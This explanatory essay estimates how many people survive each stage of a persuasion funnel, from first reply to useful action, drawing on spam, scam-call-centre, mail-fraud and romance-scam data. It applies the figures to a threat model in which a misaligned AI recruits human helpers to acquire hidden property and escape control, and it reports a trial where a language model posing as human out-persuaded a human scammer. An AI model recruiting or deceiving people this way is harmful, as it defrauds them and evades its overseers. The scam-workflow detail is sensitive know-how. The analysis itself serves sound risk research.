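# From a first reply to useful action: how many people remain at each stage of mass persuasion

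## Why might a tiny share of obedient people matter, and what is a funnel?

Mass persuasion is the attempt to change what large numbers of people believe or do by sending them messages. Advertisers, charities, political parties, armies and religious movements practise it, and so do criminals who run scams. Most people who receive such a message ignore it. Some answer, fewer spend money or time on it, and fewer still keep doing so for weeks. Salespeople usually call this pattern a funnel, a sequence of stages in which only some of the people at one stage reach the next. The loss of people between stages is called attrition.

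Funnels are relevant to a debate about artificial intelligence. An AI system running on servers has no body, so if it pursued goals its developers never intended (researchers call such a system "misaligned"), it might need people to rent buildings, move equipment or sign documents. Several writers on AI risk think it could find willing people by talking to enough of them, while others doubt that persuading individuals leads to much power at all. Part of the disagreement is about how many people would go from replying to acting. Evidence on this exists outside AI, because fraudsters, fundraisers, recruiters and online employers have long moved strangers from a first reply to a demanding action.

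### The argument from rare compliance

A politician needs close to half of the voters, but an AI looking for helpers needs only as many people as its task requires, and they don't have to be typical of the population. If it talks with 100 million people and one in 100,000 does what it asks, it has 1,000 helpers. The other 99,999,000 may find the request absurd, but if all they do is decline, they don't stop the 1,000 from helping.

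Audiences of this size already exist. OpenAI told reporters in early December 2026 that ChatGPT, its chatbot, had passed 1.2 billion weekly users, more than 100 million of them paying, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news item that relays a Bloomberg report. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* counts anyone who sent a message within a seven-day window as active. The total probably overstates the number of people. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* notes that OpenAI itself acknowledges that one person can be counted more than once because of multiple accounts, devices and cookies. Duplicates have little effect on the argument, because one in a million of 1.2 billion is 1,200 people, and it would still be 600 if half of the accounts were duplicates.

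The online essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* strengthens the case in two ways. First, it argues that an AI loses little when an attempt fails. The AI could back many human proxies, put more effort behind those who make progress and wait years, if necessary, for a crisis that gives one of them an opportunity. Second, chatbots have already swayed some people. The essay cites "AI psychosis", a loose name for cases in which people develop delusions during long conversations with a chatbot and begin to act in ways at odds with their earlier behaviour. It acknowledges that these people are likely more mentally ill than average, but predicts that better models will reach others too.

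Such cases are reasonable evidence that a compliant minority exists, but much weaker evidence that its members could accomplish anything. According to the essay, some of them "destroy their life for no gain at all", and people in that condition may be poorly suited to a job that requires money, discretion or steadiness.

### Who expects an AI to find helpers, and why

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell who later turned to AI risk, gave one of the plainest versions of this argument in 2022. He assumed AI systems about as able as people, not superhuman ones. Using published estimates of computing costs, he calculated that whoever trained the first such system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. Anyone who could switch off their servers could stop those copies, so they would want property that nobody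 suspected. Human allies could acquire it for them, and the authorities would find it hard to detect because it would officially belong to people. Karnofsky expected the systems to find allies because they could offer valuable inventions, ways to make money and sincere promises of better treatment later, and could also make threats. In his view, a fairly modest amount of property would be enough, so they would need only a small number of helpers. Those helpers would have to be rather unusual, since not everyone can take on a commercial lease or look after a room full of computers.

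Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher who later founded the evaluation organisation METR, argued in 2021 that friends and partners probably shape a person's views far more than advertisements do. Professional persuaders lack that influence, in Barnes's view, because they cannot spend hours with each target, but AI companions, tutors and assistants can. Barnes was cautious about brief contact, arguing that evolution should have left people hard to manipulate into important changes of behaviour after a short exchange with someone they have no reason to trust. Barnes also judged the whole danger from persuasion to be perhaps ten times smaller than that from more standard failures to align AI. In one of the futures Barnes sketched, one per cent of people have given money to a cult that uses AI, or chat regularly with an AI that promotes one. Because chatting takes much less commitment than giving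 money, that one per cent could consist almost entirely of people who would never give any.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, go furthest. Their book argues that loss of control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). In the book's extinction story, the AI acts in the physical world partly through people it pays or deceives. A courier who accepts a job for a fair wage has not been persuaded in the way a cult member has, so the relevant comparison for paid helpers is ordinary online hiring rather than cults.

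A 2026 essay, *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, objects to picturing the AI as a salesman. Its author expects people to trust capable systems because doing so benefits them, and sees a danger that nobody will notice the one false claim among many correct ones. In the main example, a busy politician's AI is right about most things for months, then reports that a longtime adviser is disloyal. The author makes the fairly modest claim that such an AI could get most people to do something "slightly crazy", though not to believe that one plus one is three.

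Evidence about strangers fits this version least well. The politician has been taking the system's advice for months before it suggests anything harmful, so the system does not face the early dropouts that a scammer or a fundraiser does. But human technical advisers, who often have biases of their own, are in much the same position, and politicians do not simply do as they say.

### Who doubts it

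The best-known doubters, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, predict in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interest. They argue that persuasion, like election forecasting, involves a large amount of error that no skill can remove, and that good human persuaders already work near the limit. They also object to the usual tests. In one evaluation of language models that they discuss, some tasks ended by asking whether the subject now believed a claim, which required no sacrifice. Others asked for something small, such as giving up a £20 bonus to charity, and people often give to charity without being persuaded. Such results reveal little about whether anyone would do something dangerous.

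*AI is not normal technology*, a published reply, expects the evidence to falsify both predictions. But the argument from rare compliance can survive even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about persuasion, because a machine that persuades about as well as a trained person, in a hundred million conversations at once, would be enough. If their prediction is correct, the success rates of human persuaders are a fair guide to those of an AI.

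*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* responds to a different doubt, raised by a friend of the author. The friend argued that software stays vulnerable until somebody patches it, whereas people notice strange events, warn each other and push back. The friend added that so many others already compete for power that easy routes to it seldom stay open. The essay answers that Lenin, Hitler and Bonaparte took power anyway. These examples show that resistance sometimes fails, but not how often, and for each of these men a great many ambitious people got nowhere.

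### From a reply to a useful action

The calculation with 100 million people went from conversation to obedience in a single step, with a single invented share. That is where the argument is most open to objection. A person who replies is not yet a person who helps. Several different things have to happen in between, and people drop out at each of them for different reasons. In order, the stages are:

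1. First reply: any response to a first contact, such as an answer, a click or a sign-up, that costs the person almost nothing.
2. First costly step: the first act that costs the person something, such as a payment, private data or an hour of work.
3. Sustained compliance: continuing to do what is asked over several requests or weeks.
4. Capability: having the money, skills, access or location that the task needs. Someone who keeps complying and also meets this condition is a capable complier.
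5. Useful action: completing the task well enough, and in time, to serve the purpose of whoever asked for it.

A stranger might ask people to house some computer equipment. Someone who writes back "tell me more" has given a first reply. If that person then spends an evening clearing out a garage, they have put in effort for the first time. Over the next month the stranger makes further requests, perhaps to buy cables or to be at home for a delivery, and a spouse or a bank may begin to ask questions. Even if the person carries on, the garage may lack the electrical supply that the machines need, in which case their willingness achieves very little. A person with a suitable garage can still connect the equipment wrongly or finish a month too late.

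Capability differs from the earlier stages because people cannot simply choose to have it. A good argument can make a reluctant person willing, but it cannot give them a pilot's licence or a laboratory key.

Under these definitions, the 1.2 billion people who use ChatGPT each week are an upper limit on how many people one service could approach. The number of first replies would be some unknown fraction of that total, because somebody who asks for a soup recipe has not responded to any approach.

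### The formula and a toy case

The share of people at one stage who reach the next is the stage rate. To find how many people remain at the end, one multiplies:

expected number = first replies × the product of the stage rates

The expected number of people who complete a useful action is N = R × p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄. R is the number of first replies, p₁ is the share of repliers who take a first step that requires some sacrifice, p₂ is the share of that group who keep complying, p₃ is the share of continuing compliers who are capable, and p₄ is the share of capable compliers who complete a useful action. Without p₄, the formula gives the expected number of capable compliers.

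Each rate is conditional on all the stages before it. This is easy to get wrong because the easiest figure to find usually describes the general population. Suppose one adult in a hundred is licensed to drive a heavy lorry. Among people who have spent a month doing favours for a stranger, perhaps only one in a thousand holds the licence, since they may have the time because they lack steady work. If the appeal was aimed at drivers, the share might instead be higher than one in a hundred. The formula is correct in both cases as long as p₃ is the share among those who actually reached that stage, but dependence between stages makes it risky to borrow rates from different groups of people.

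Suppose 1,000,000 people send a first reply. To keep the arithmetic easy, we use invented rates: one in ten repliers takes a costly step, one in ten of those keeps complying, and one in a hundred of those is capable. That leaves 100,000 people after the first costly step, 10,000 who keep complying and 100 capable compliers. The yield is the number of capable compliers or useful actions per million first replies. Here it is 100 capable compliers, or 50 useful actions if half of them complete the task.

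| Case | Take a costly step | Keep complying | Capable compliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy case | 100,000 | 10,000 | 100 |
| One in 100 takes a costly step | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| One in 100 of those continues | 100,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| One in 1,000 of those is capable | 100,000 | 10,000 | 10 |
| All three rates ten times lower | 10,000 | 100 | 0.1 |

If any one of the three rates is ten times lower, 10 people remain. A tenfold error in the least-studied stage therefore changes the answer as much as a tenfold error in the best-studied one. If all three rates are ten times lower, the expected number is 0.1, or one capable complier for every ten campaigns of this size. This is an average, so a single campaign may end with more people or with none. Some tasks also need a team rather than one person.

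The same arithmetic can also support the argument from rare compliance. If all 1.2 billion weekly users of ChatGPT gave a first reply, which is quite unrealistic, the toy rates would leave 120,000 capable compliers, and the rates in the last row of the table would still leave 120. For the expected number to fall below one, the product of the three rates would have to be more than 100,000 times smaller than in the toy case. Attrition at one stage could hardly reduce it that much, but several severe losses in a row might, as might a task that very few people anywhere can perform.

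The calculation assumes that the number of people the AI reaches, the cost of its messages, and the number of recipients who go to the police are fixed, but in practice all three vary. Contacting ten times as many people also gives ten times as many people a reason to report the campaign, and a single early report could end it before anyone reaches the later stages.

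## How many people who respond to a stranger take a first costly step?

The toy case assumed that one in ten people who reply to a stranger take a costly step. Published figures for this step range from about 1 in 12 million to nearly one half, partly because they have different denominators. Some are shares of all messages sent, some of the people who answered, and some of the people who later complained to a consumer organisation. The formula's p₁ is a share of the people who answered, so the other figures need converting before they can be used.

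Most of this evidence comes from fraud, where strangers routinely ask for something costly and researchers have had good reason to count the results.

### Clicks on unsolicited email

*Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) investigates how often spam leads to a sale. Spammers don't publish their sales figures, and sending spam for research would raise legal and ethical problems, so the researchers infiltrated Storm, a botnet, which is a network of infected computers that criminals control remotely. They ran eight machines that relayed orders from Storm's operators to the infected computers, and changed the links in the spam as the orders passed through. Storm sent the spam it would have sent anyway, but the changed links led to a harmless copy of the advertised website, where the researchers could count visits.

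One campaign advertised an online pharmacy that mainly sold "male-enhancement" drugs. Over 26 days in spring 2008 the counts were:

- 347,590,389 emails that the botnet tried to send, to about 214 million different addresses
- about 82.7 million emails that the receiving mail servers accepted
- 10,522 visits to the copied site, leaving out automated visitors
- 28 attempts to buy something

Nobody paid, because the copied site returned an error at the checkout, but the researchers assumed that each attempt would have become a sale. On that assumption, there was one sale per 12.4 million emails sent, one per 3 million delivered, and one per 376 visits, or 0.27%. Since a click is the first reply here, the 0.27% corresponds to p₁. It is based on only 28 people, and chance alone could put the true rate anywhere from about 0.18% to 0.38%.

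The rate per email mostly reflects spam filtering. When the researchers had Storm send the pharmacy messages to their own test accounts, only about 1 in 15,000 reached the inbox at Gmail, and none did at Hotmail. People who never saw the offer had no chance to refuse it, so the rate of 1 in 12 million is poor evidence that people are hard to persuade.

Storm also sent emails that appeared to announce an electronic postcard from a friend. Visitors to that site had to download and run a program, which on the real site would have infected their computer. In the March campaign 316 of 3,827 visitors ran it, and around April Fools' Day 225 of 2,721 did. Both rates are 8.3%, about 31 times the pharmacy rate. The sender and the method were the same, but the pharmacy's customers knew they were about to spend roughly $100, whereas the postcard seemed free. A card from a friend may also be more appealing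 than pills from a stranger. Because the risk of infection was hidden from visitors, running the program is a doubtful example of a first costly step.

Kanich and colleagues strongly caution against using their rates to justify assumptions in any other context. Their pharmacy result is still good evidence that p₁ can be well below 1% when the reply is only a click and the next step is an open request for money.

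### Telephone calls from a fictitious agency

In *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams*, Yu, Mottola and colleagues (2023) tested an approach by a live caller, who can reassure a person who hesitates in a way that a website cannot. The team came from Rush University in Chicago and the education foundation of FINRA, a body that oversees American stockbrokers. They invented a "US Retirement Protection Task Force" and contacted 644 older adults, with an average age of almost 86, already taking part in a long-running Rush study of ageing. The participants did not know that it was a test, and an ethics board approved the deception.

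In the autumn of 2021 the team sent each person two letters and tried to phone them twice. It also emailed the 223 people whose email addresses it had. The story was that someone had made suspicious changes to a file connected with the person's Social Security and Medicare benefits, and that the agency needed to check whether they were genuine.

Of the 644 people, 441 (68.5%) neither answered the calls nor rang the agency's number. Another 97 (15.1%) spoke to the agent but were suspicious and gave no information. The researchers described the remaining 106 (16.4%) as having "converted".

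A person counted as converted if they spoke to the agent without scepticism, confirmed that they had not changed their account, name or address, or gave the last four digits of their Social Security number. A person could therefore convert without giving up anything valuable. About 12% of everyone contacted, or some 77 people, gave personal information, and close to 5%, or about 30, gave the Social Security digits. Among the 203 people who spoke to the agent, those shares were about 38% and 15%.

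Even 203 is a generous count of first replies, because 186 of those people had only answered a phone call. The other 17 called the number in the letter or email, and 12 of them (71%) converted, compared with about half of those who answered a call. Seventeen people are too few for a reliable rate, but a higher rate makes sense because someone who calls back has already shown some belief in the story. Email achieved much less, with 143 people opening the message and 8 clicking on the link.

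Yu and colleagues think that real criminals would do better, because their agent applied no pressure, the agency did not exist, and the participants were unusually well educated. But real criminals might also do worse, because the participants had volunteered for yearly examinations by researchers and may be more cooperative than most people their age when an official-sounding stranger calls. The agent also never asked for money, so the experiment is strong evidence about how readily older people share information but much weaker evidence about how readily anyone pays.

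### People who had reported a scam

The most detailed breakdown for payments comes from DeLiema, Fletcher and colleagues (2019), in *Exposed to Scams*. They emailed more than 90,000 people who had filed a report with Scam Tracker, a website run by the Better Business Bureau, a North American consumer organisation, and received 1,408 eligible responses. Of these respondents, 47% had refused to deal with the scammer at all, 30% had engaged without losing money, and 23% had engaged and lost money. Therefore, about 43% of those who engaged (23/53) lost money.

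It depended heavily on how the scam reached people. The last column here divides the third by the second.

| First contact | Engaged | Lost money | Lost money, among those who engaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 39% | 11% | 28% |
| Post | 40% | 12% | 30% |
| Email | 42% | 13% | 31% |
| Social media | 91% | 53% | 58% |
| Website | 81% | 50% | 62% |

The share was about 30% each for telephone, post and email, and about twice that for websites and social media. Shopping probably explains much of the difference. In online purchase scams, 84% of respondents engaged and 47% lost money, often because they ordered goods that never arrived. Many of them had already decided to buy something before they came across the scammer, so they needed little persuading to pay. The 30% figure is a better guide for unsolicited approaches.

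Even 30% is probably too high, because people who lose money have more reason to file a report than people who talk to a scammer for two minutes and hang up. The median loss in the survey was $600, compared with $152 in Scam Tracker's own 2018 report, and DeLiema and colleagues suspect that people with larger losses were more willing to answer the survey. They also caution that the sample may not represent fraud targets in general.

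Some people stop at this stage because somebody else steps in. One in five of those who engaged said that a bank, shop or other organisation had tried to intervene, and 51% of that group avoided a loss. The survey report describes this as promising, but 57% of everyone who engaged avoided a loss, so the 51% figure alone does not show that intervening works. It may still work, because bank tellers and cashiers usually meet people who are just about to pay, and most of the people they tried to stop might otherwise have gone ahead.

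### Why only 4% of Social Security reports involved a loss

DeLiema and Witt (2021), in *Mixed Methods Analysis of Consumer Fraud Reports of the Social Security Administration*, found a far lower loss rate in a much larger set of complaints. They analysed 209,344 reports, filed from 2018 to 2020, about callers who pretended to be Social Security officials and threatened people with arrest. Of these reports, 8,779 (4.2%) involved a loss.

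The 4.2% is about a tenth of the 43% above, but it is a share of everyone who complained. The scam typically opened with a recorded message asking the listener to press 1, and many complainants had recognised the fraud at once and were tired of the calls. They are comparable to the 47% in the earlier survey who refused to engage.

The closest match in that survey is the tax collection scam, in which the caller also poses as a government official and threatens arrest. Of 200 people who reported one, 15% engaged and 3% lost money. The two datasets therefore agree quite well when the type of scam and the starting group are similar. About 20% of those who engaged lost money, but that is only about 6 people out of 30.

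The 4.2% is also a share of the people who complained, not of everyone called. DeLiema and Witt cite a survey in which nearly half of American adults, well over 100 million people, said the scam had targeted them within three months. They also cite an estimate that only 4.8% of fraud victims report to the Federal Trade Commission or the Better Business Bureau. If that estimate holds for this scam, the 8,779 reported losses imply roughly 183,000 victims, or fewer than 2 in every 1,000 people called. On these figures, the fraud succeeded with about 0.2% of the people called, 4% of those who complained and perhaps 20% of those who engaged.

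### What remains after matching the starting groups

The table below sets the main results side by side.

| Study | Starting group | Costly step | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kanich and colleagues | Pharmacy emails sent | Attempted purchase | 0.000008% |
| Kanich and colleagues | Visits to the pharmacy site | Attempted purchase | 0.27% |
| Yu and colleagues | People contacted | Personal information | about 12% |
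| Yu and colleagues | People who spoke to the agent | Personal information | about 38% |
| Yu and colleagues | People who spoke to the agent | Social Security digits | about 15% |
| DeLiema and Witt | People who reported the scam | Loss of money | 4.2% |
| DeLiema and colleagues | People who reported any scam | Loss of money | 23% |
| DeLiema and colleagues | Reporters who had engaged | Loss of money | 43% |

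The highest rate is more than five million times the lowest. Counting from visits rather than emails reduces the gap by a factor of about 33,000. The rates are then 43% and 0.27%, and the higher is about 160 times the lower.

Part of that remaining difference comes from who enters the sample. Storm's operators wrote to anyone whose address they had, and the researchers could observe every click. Scam Tracker contains only people who remembered an incident and chose to report it, and fewer than 2% of those invited completed the survey. There is no good way to calculate how much this selection raises the loss rate.

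How demanding the step is also matters, and the comparisons here are better because each comes from a single study. The pharmacy and postcard sites differed by a factor of 31. Among people in the Chicago experiment who spoke to the same agent and heard the same story, about 38% gave some personal information but only 15% gave part of their Social Security number.

The effect of a live person is harder to estimate. A caller can answer objections, and victims of the Social Security scam said that when they began to have doubts, a second caller posed as a police officer. Yet in the 2019 survey, people who engaged after a telephone call were no more likely to lose money than people who engaged after an email. Those who engage with an email scam may often correspond with a person too, in which case both groups had someone trying to persuade them. The pharmacy's visitors had no such contact, which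 may be one reason so few of them tried to buy.

### Newer surveys and a trial with an AI

More recent surveys have the same problem with definitions. The Global Anti-Scam Alliance's *Global Scams on the Rise* (2025) draws on 46,000 adults in 42 markets. In the past 12 months, 57% of them had experienced a scam and 23% had lost money. Dividing the second figure by the first gives 40%, which is close to the 43% from 2019 but doesn't confirm it, because the newer figure covers a whole year of attempts. The alliance's *Global State of Scams* (2025) reports that 13% of adults encounter a scam at least once a day. Someone who answers twenty scammers in a year and pays one of them counts as a victim in the survey, although only 5% of that person's replies led to a payment.

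Official Australian figures are far lower. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *1 in 7 Australians experienced personal fraud* (2026) estimates that 2.7% of people, about 600,000, experienced a scam in 2024-25. The bureau counts people only if they responded to the scam by asking for more information, opening a link, or providing money or personal details. The bureau's *Personal Fraud* (2025) put the share at 3.1% the year before.

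The National Anti-Scam Centre's *Key Statistics* (2024) reports that about 65% of Australians have been exposed to a scam and about 2.5% have experienced one. Exposure seems similar to that in the global survey, where seven in ten adults had encountered a scam, so the gap between 2.7% and 57% probably has more to do with what "experienced" means and how each survey found its respondents than with where they live. If both Australian figures refer to similar periods, roughly 4% of exposed Australians responded. That rate describes the step from contact to first reply, but it is little help in estimating p₁, because asking a question and sending money both count as a response.

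The most relevant recent experiment, *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), replaced the human scammer with a language model. For a week, 22 participants exchanged messages with a human operator and a model set up to text like a human, and were told that both were people. When the two eventually made a request, 46% complied with the model's and 18% with the human's.

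The trial had so few participants that the gap amounts to about six people. Participants had also agreed in advance to a week of conversation, a much larger commitment than a first reply, so 46% would be too high as a general estimate of p₁. The trial does make it hard to argue that people drop out sooner when they are talking to a machine, at least if they do not know it is one.

### A range for the first costly step

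A defensible range for p₁ is 0.3% to 40%. The low end applies when people click on an unsolicited advertisement and are then openly asked for money. The high end applies when people are already in conversation and the request seems routine, like confirming personal details to an official.

We would use about 5% as a single working value. This is well below the rates of 15% to 30% for people who had spoken to a caller or engaged with an unsolicited approach, because those samples probably contain too many compliant people and because some replies are only clicks. It is close to the 7% deposit rate in leaked files from scam call centres, which we examine in the next section. Choosing a value between 3% and 10% is largely a matter of judgement.

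A million first replies would lead to 3,000 people taking a costly step at the low end, 50,000 at the working value and 400,000 at the high end. The toy case's 100,000 is within this range but is twice the working value. An AI that asked strangers to house computer equipment would be holding a conversation, which favours a higher rate, but its request would be more conspicuous than one for the last four digits of a number. None of these studies measured responses to such a strange request.

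## How many people who take a first step keep complying?

Measuring p₂, the share who keep complying, requires following the same people after their first step. Most studies of that step ended too early to do this. The Chicago agent never followed up with a bigger request, and the pharmacy study didn't follow customers past the checkout.

Fraudulent businesses keep databases that track their customers over time, because much of their income comes from repeat payments. Journalists and police have obtained several of these databases.

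### From an advertisement to the "retention" department

The fullest set of records became public in March 2025 through an investigation called Scam Empire. An anonymous source had given Swedish Television 1.9 terabytes of files from two groups of call centres that sold fake investments. The broadcaster examined the files with the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), a network of investigative journalists, and about 30 other media partners. According to Qurium's *Scam Empire FAQ*, the smaller group employed about 85 people in Tbilisi, Georgia, in April 2024. The larger group employed at least 480 in August 2023 and has had offices in Israel, Bulgaria, Ukraine, Spain and Cyprus.

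*The Milking*, by Qurium, a digital-security organisation that also worked on the leak, describes how a customer moved through the business. People first saw an advertisement on social media and filled in a form with their contact details. A marketing firm then passed them to a call centre as leads. An agent from the "conversion" department phoned within a day, sometimes within minutes. The agent asked about age, job and savings, had the person upload an identity document and a utility bill, and requested a first deposit of $250. The next day a "retention" agent called and posed as the customer's personal trading expert. Many victims stayed in contact with these agents for six months or more.

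Filling in the form is a first reply, and paying the deposit is a first costly step. Uploading a passport also counts as a costly step, because a passport is private data. Some people may have uploaded one and then refused to pay, so the deposit rate may somewhat understate p₁.

*Scam empire*, an investigative story reprinted by the European Press Prize, follows Annika Gustafson, a retired journalist in northern Sweden who needed money for dental work. In October 2023 she answered a Facebook advertisement and paid about $250. A man who called himself Anthony Adams then began phoning her, sometimes several times a day. On the first call he told her she had already made $19. In January he asked for $2,500, and she sent it, although she had only about $650 available. Three days later the fake trading site displayed a balance of $6,288. Adams then proposed a much larger investment and filled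 in loan applications for her until a lender agreed to about €9,000. She sent that too, and soon had no money left.

Each of her payments was several times larger than the one before. Cases like hers explain how the business made its money, but they don't show how common they were.

### One registrant in fourteen

About 1 in 14 people who registered made a first deposit, or 7%. Qurium (2025), in an article on the marketing firms, takes this rate from the larger network's internal "conversion reports". That network received over $247 million from nearly 27,000 people between January 2021 and December 2024. Two further figures follow from these:

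- $247 million ÷ 27,000 payers ≈ $9,100 per payer
- 27,000 payers ÷ 0.07 ≈ 386,000 registrations

The number of registrations is less certain because it depends on the 7% rate holding in every country for four years. A rate of 5% would mean 540,000 registrations, and 10% would mean 270,000. The Georgian group took $35.3 million from 6,179 people, or about $5,700 each.

Reaching 7% took a great deal of calling. The Irish Times (2025) reports that the Georgian files include recordings of more than a million calls, or over 160 for each person who paid. Qurium counts more than 20,000 hours of recordings from the same centre, so the average call lasted little more than a minute, and most must have ended almost at once. In the larger network, internal guidelines required agents to phone each of their assigned clients three times per shift. A single polite request would probably have produced a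 much lower rate.

### How many paid only once?

Deposits from 2024 suggest that most people did not keep paying, despite the average of $9,100. The South African investigative newsroom amaBhungane analysed them in Daily Maverick's *Scam Empire (Part One)* (2025). Half of the deposits were a customer's first, but follow-up deposits made up 97% of the value.

The average follow-up was therefore about 32 times as large as the average first deposit. If first deposits were around $250, follow-ups were around $8,100. With one follow-up for every first deposit, the average payer sent about $8,300 in total. That is reasonably close to the $9,100 above, which comes from separate totals.

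None of the published accounts gives the share of people who paid only once. The one-to-one ratio does narrow it down, because a few people who paid many times would leave fewer follow-ups for everyone else. If the business was roughly stable, so that late payments from 2023 customers offset those that 2024 customers had yet to make, the possibilities look like this:

| Follow-up deposits per repeat payer | Share of payers who paid again | Later payments per repeat payer |
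|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | $8,100 |
| 2 | 50% | $16,200 |
| 4 | 25% | $32,300 |
| 12 | 8% | $97,000 |

The first row is very unlikely, since agents kept asking for more and some customers are known to have paid several times. Customers may also have split one large investment into several transfers, in which case the true answer would be further down the table. A share between 10% and 50% seems most plausible. If so, at least half of the payers lost only their first deposit, and hardly anyone lost close to the average.

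Even the last row is less unusual than it looks. Reporters found 206 people in the files who said the call centres had cheated them, and their confirmed losses totalled more than $20 million, an average of about $97,000. These people are probably not typical even of repeat payers, because reporters have reason to look for large losses. Daily Maverick also describes an agent who took $5 million from one Briton, about 2% of everything the larger network received in four years. By contrast, one platform that targeted South Americans collected R64 million from at least 2,000 people, an average of at most about $1,800.

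### Mail fraud, where the count is complete

The US Postal Inspection Service seized the customer databases of four fraudulent mail schemes that operated between 1999 and 2018, two selling fake sweepstakes and lotteries and two selling psychic readings. In *Using Scammers’ Data to Estimate the Impact and Importance of Preventing Repeat…*, Langton, DeLiema and colleagues (2025) found that 62% of the victims had responded to more than one mailing, so 38% paid only once. The 62% includes the 8.8% of all victims who responded more than 20 times and lost $1,771 on average.

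The combined records cover 1,383,755 victims and almost 11.9 million payments, according to the National Institute of Justice's *Insights Into Mail Fraud Come From Scammers' Own Records* (2025). Victims who paid more than 20 times supplied 62% of the revenue, while the others lost about $104 each. Those who paid more than once made about 13 payments on average, or 12 after the first. The last row of the table above reflects this pattern.

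62% is a generous estimate of p₂ for two reasons. The researchers linked customers across all four schemes, so some repeat payers had answered a different scheme rather than stayed with the same one. The second payment also came an average of 201 days after the first, which looks more like falling for a new letter than following a series of instructions.

The payments were also small. Sweepstakes customers sent about $23 each time, and psychic customers sent about $20 the first time and about $32 each time after that. Over the years, the average mail-fraud victim made nearly nine payments, whereas the average call-centre customer made about two deposits, the second usually very large. This contrast is consistent with people dropping out sooner when each request is for more money, but the schemes differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of price.

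In the mail records, the gap between later payments shrank to 20 days among people who paid more than 20 times. This matters for an AI with a long list of tasks because it may mean that compliance becomes a habit. But it may also mean that only people who had always answered quickly could reach 20 payments before the schemes closed.

### Why the payments stopped

Some customers stopped because they had run out of money. The Georgian group had a "recovery" department, whose agents contacted people after the fraud had come to light and offered to retrieve their money for a fee. According to Qurium, it was not very successful because its targets had no money left and had become more suspicious. Running out of money matters much less when requests take time rather than savings, since people have new free time each week. Fraud records may therefore understate how long people would continue with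 tasks that cost them little or no money.

Others stopped because they no longer believed the story. One agent wrote that a Canadian customer knew he was dealing with a scammer and would not invest more. Banks and payment companies interrupted some transfers, including one of Gustafson's, but her agent found another route for the money.

Farran and Lozovsky (2025), in *These 81 Investment Platforms Were Part of a Scam Network*, looked at ten of the network's brands after regulators had publicly warned about them. Deposits typically fell to almost nothing within months, and then another brand took over. Customers may have heeded the warnings, but the managers also routinely retired a brand once a regulator had named it, so the fall in deposits doesn't show how many people left.

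### What a fee of $1,000 implies

The call centres paid their marketing firms only when a lead made a first deposit. According to Qurium, the fee was roughly $1,000 per person and varied by country, with $1,250 paid for a Spaniard and $1,350 for a Canadian. Daily Maverick gives a range of $750 to $1,100.

Each new payer therefore initially brought in about $250 and cost about $1,000, so the centre lost about $750, before salaries, on anyone who never paid again. The managers must have expected later payments to average well over $750 per new payer. The actual average was about $8,900.

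The fee is good evidence about this average, because the fraudsters were risking their own money, but it is poor evidence about how many people paid again. The centres would have recovered the $750 whether 30% of payers each sent another $2,500 or 2.5% each sent another $30,000. Both cases are worth the same to someone who wants money, but the first is worth twelve times as much to someone who wants helpers, because twelve times as many people remain.

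The leak's marketing figures also make the number of payers somewhat uncertain. Recruiting 27,000 payers at $1,000 each would cost $27 million, or 11% of the takings, which is consistent with Qurium's report that marketing consumed at least 10%. But amaBhungane estimates that marketing cost $36 million to $50 million up to January 2024, which at the prices it gives implies at least 45,000 payers. If so, the average payer sent closer to $5,000. amaBhungane later found that one South African company in the network had sent a marketing hub $7.5 million, about 60% of what the company's platforms took in during 2024. The company may have been paying for the rest of the network too, so the 60% is not a reliable rate for the whole business.

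### Romance-scam compounds

In the call centres, people paid first and came to trust their agent later, whereas romance fraudsters build trust for days or weeks, posing as a friend or lover, before mentioning money. By the first payment, the victim has already put many hours into the relationship.

Much of this work takes place in guarded compounds in Southeast Asia, where traffickers hold many workers against their will. OPB's *Inside a huge compound on Thailand-Cambodia border where 10,000 workers scammed people* (2026) cites a United Nations estimate of around 300,000 workers in the region.

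One of them, Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, smuggled his records out of a centre in Myanmar to the Associated Press (AP). The records show that he targeted some 50,000 people in at least 17 countries in one month, according to ABC News' *Four days to make victims fall in love* (2026). He posed as a 28-year-old woman from Singapore and used software built on American AI models. On a typical shift he chatted with more than 100 people at once, and his supervisors gave him four days to make each of them fall in love.

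The records, as AP describes them, do not show how many of the 50,000 paid, but they suggest that very few completed the full conversation. Someone who handles about 100 conversations at a time and spends four days on each can complete roughly 750 in a month, or 1.5% of 50,000. The rest presumably never answered or dropped out early.

The worldwide proceeds of online scams also give a crude upper limit on the share who paid. Jürgen Stock, a former head of Interpol, has put them at about $500 billion a year. If the 300,000 compound workers collected all of it, which greatly overstates their take, each would bring in about $139,000 a month. According to official figures in Fortune (2026), Americans who reported romance scams last year lost about $26,500 each, so $139,000 is roughly what five of them lost. Five out of 50,000 is 1 in 10,000. The true share could be higher if Koorimannil's targets,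 who included a sheep farmer in Kyrgyzstan and a tailor in Kurdistan, had much less to lose than Americans, and it could be far lower if he contacted more people than most workers do. Because this is a share of everyone he approached, it combines the first reply with both later stages and can't serve as p₂.

A second leak came from a worker in a compound in the Golden Triangle, where Myanmar, Laos and Thailand meet, who sent material to the magazine WIRED while he was still inside. The Online Journalism Awards' *He Leaked the Secrets of a Southeast Asian Scam Compound* lists scam guides, scripts, enough information to draw an organisation chart, and 4,000 pages of chats between workers and bosses. This material is excellent evidence of how the work was organised, but, as with the first leak, the list includes no count of targets or payers.

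Such counts may well exist. C4ADS (2026), a research group that worked with AP, examined software from the compounds and found a program that lets scammers track their targets and pass victims from one worker to another. The compounds could probably use it to calculate what share of targets continue at each stage.

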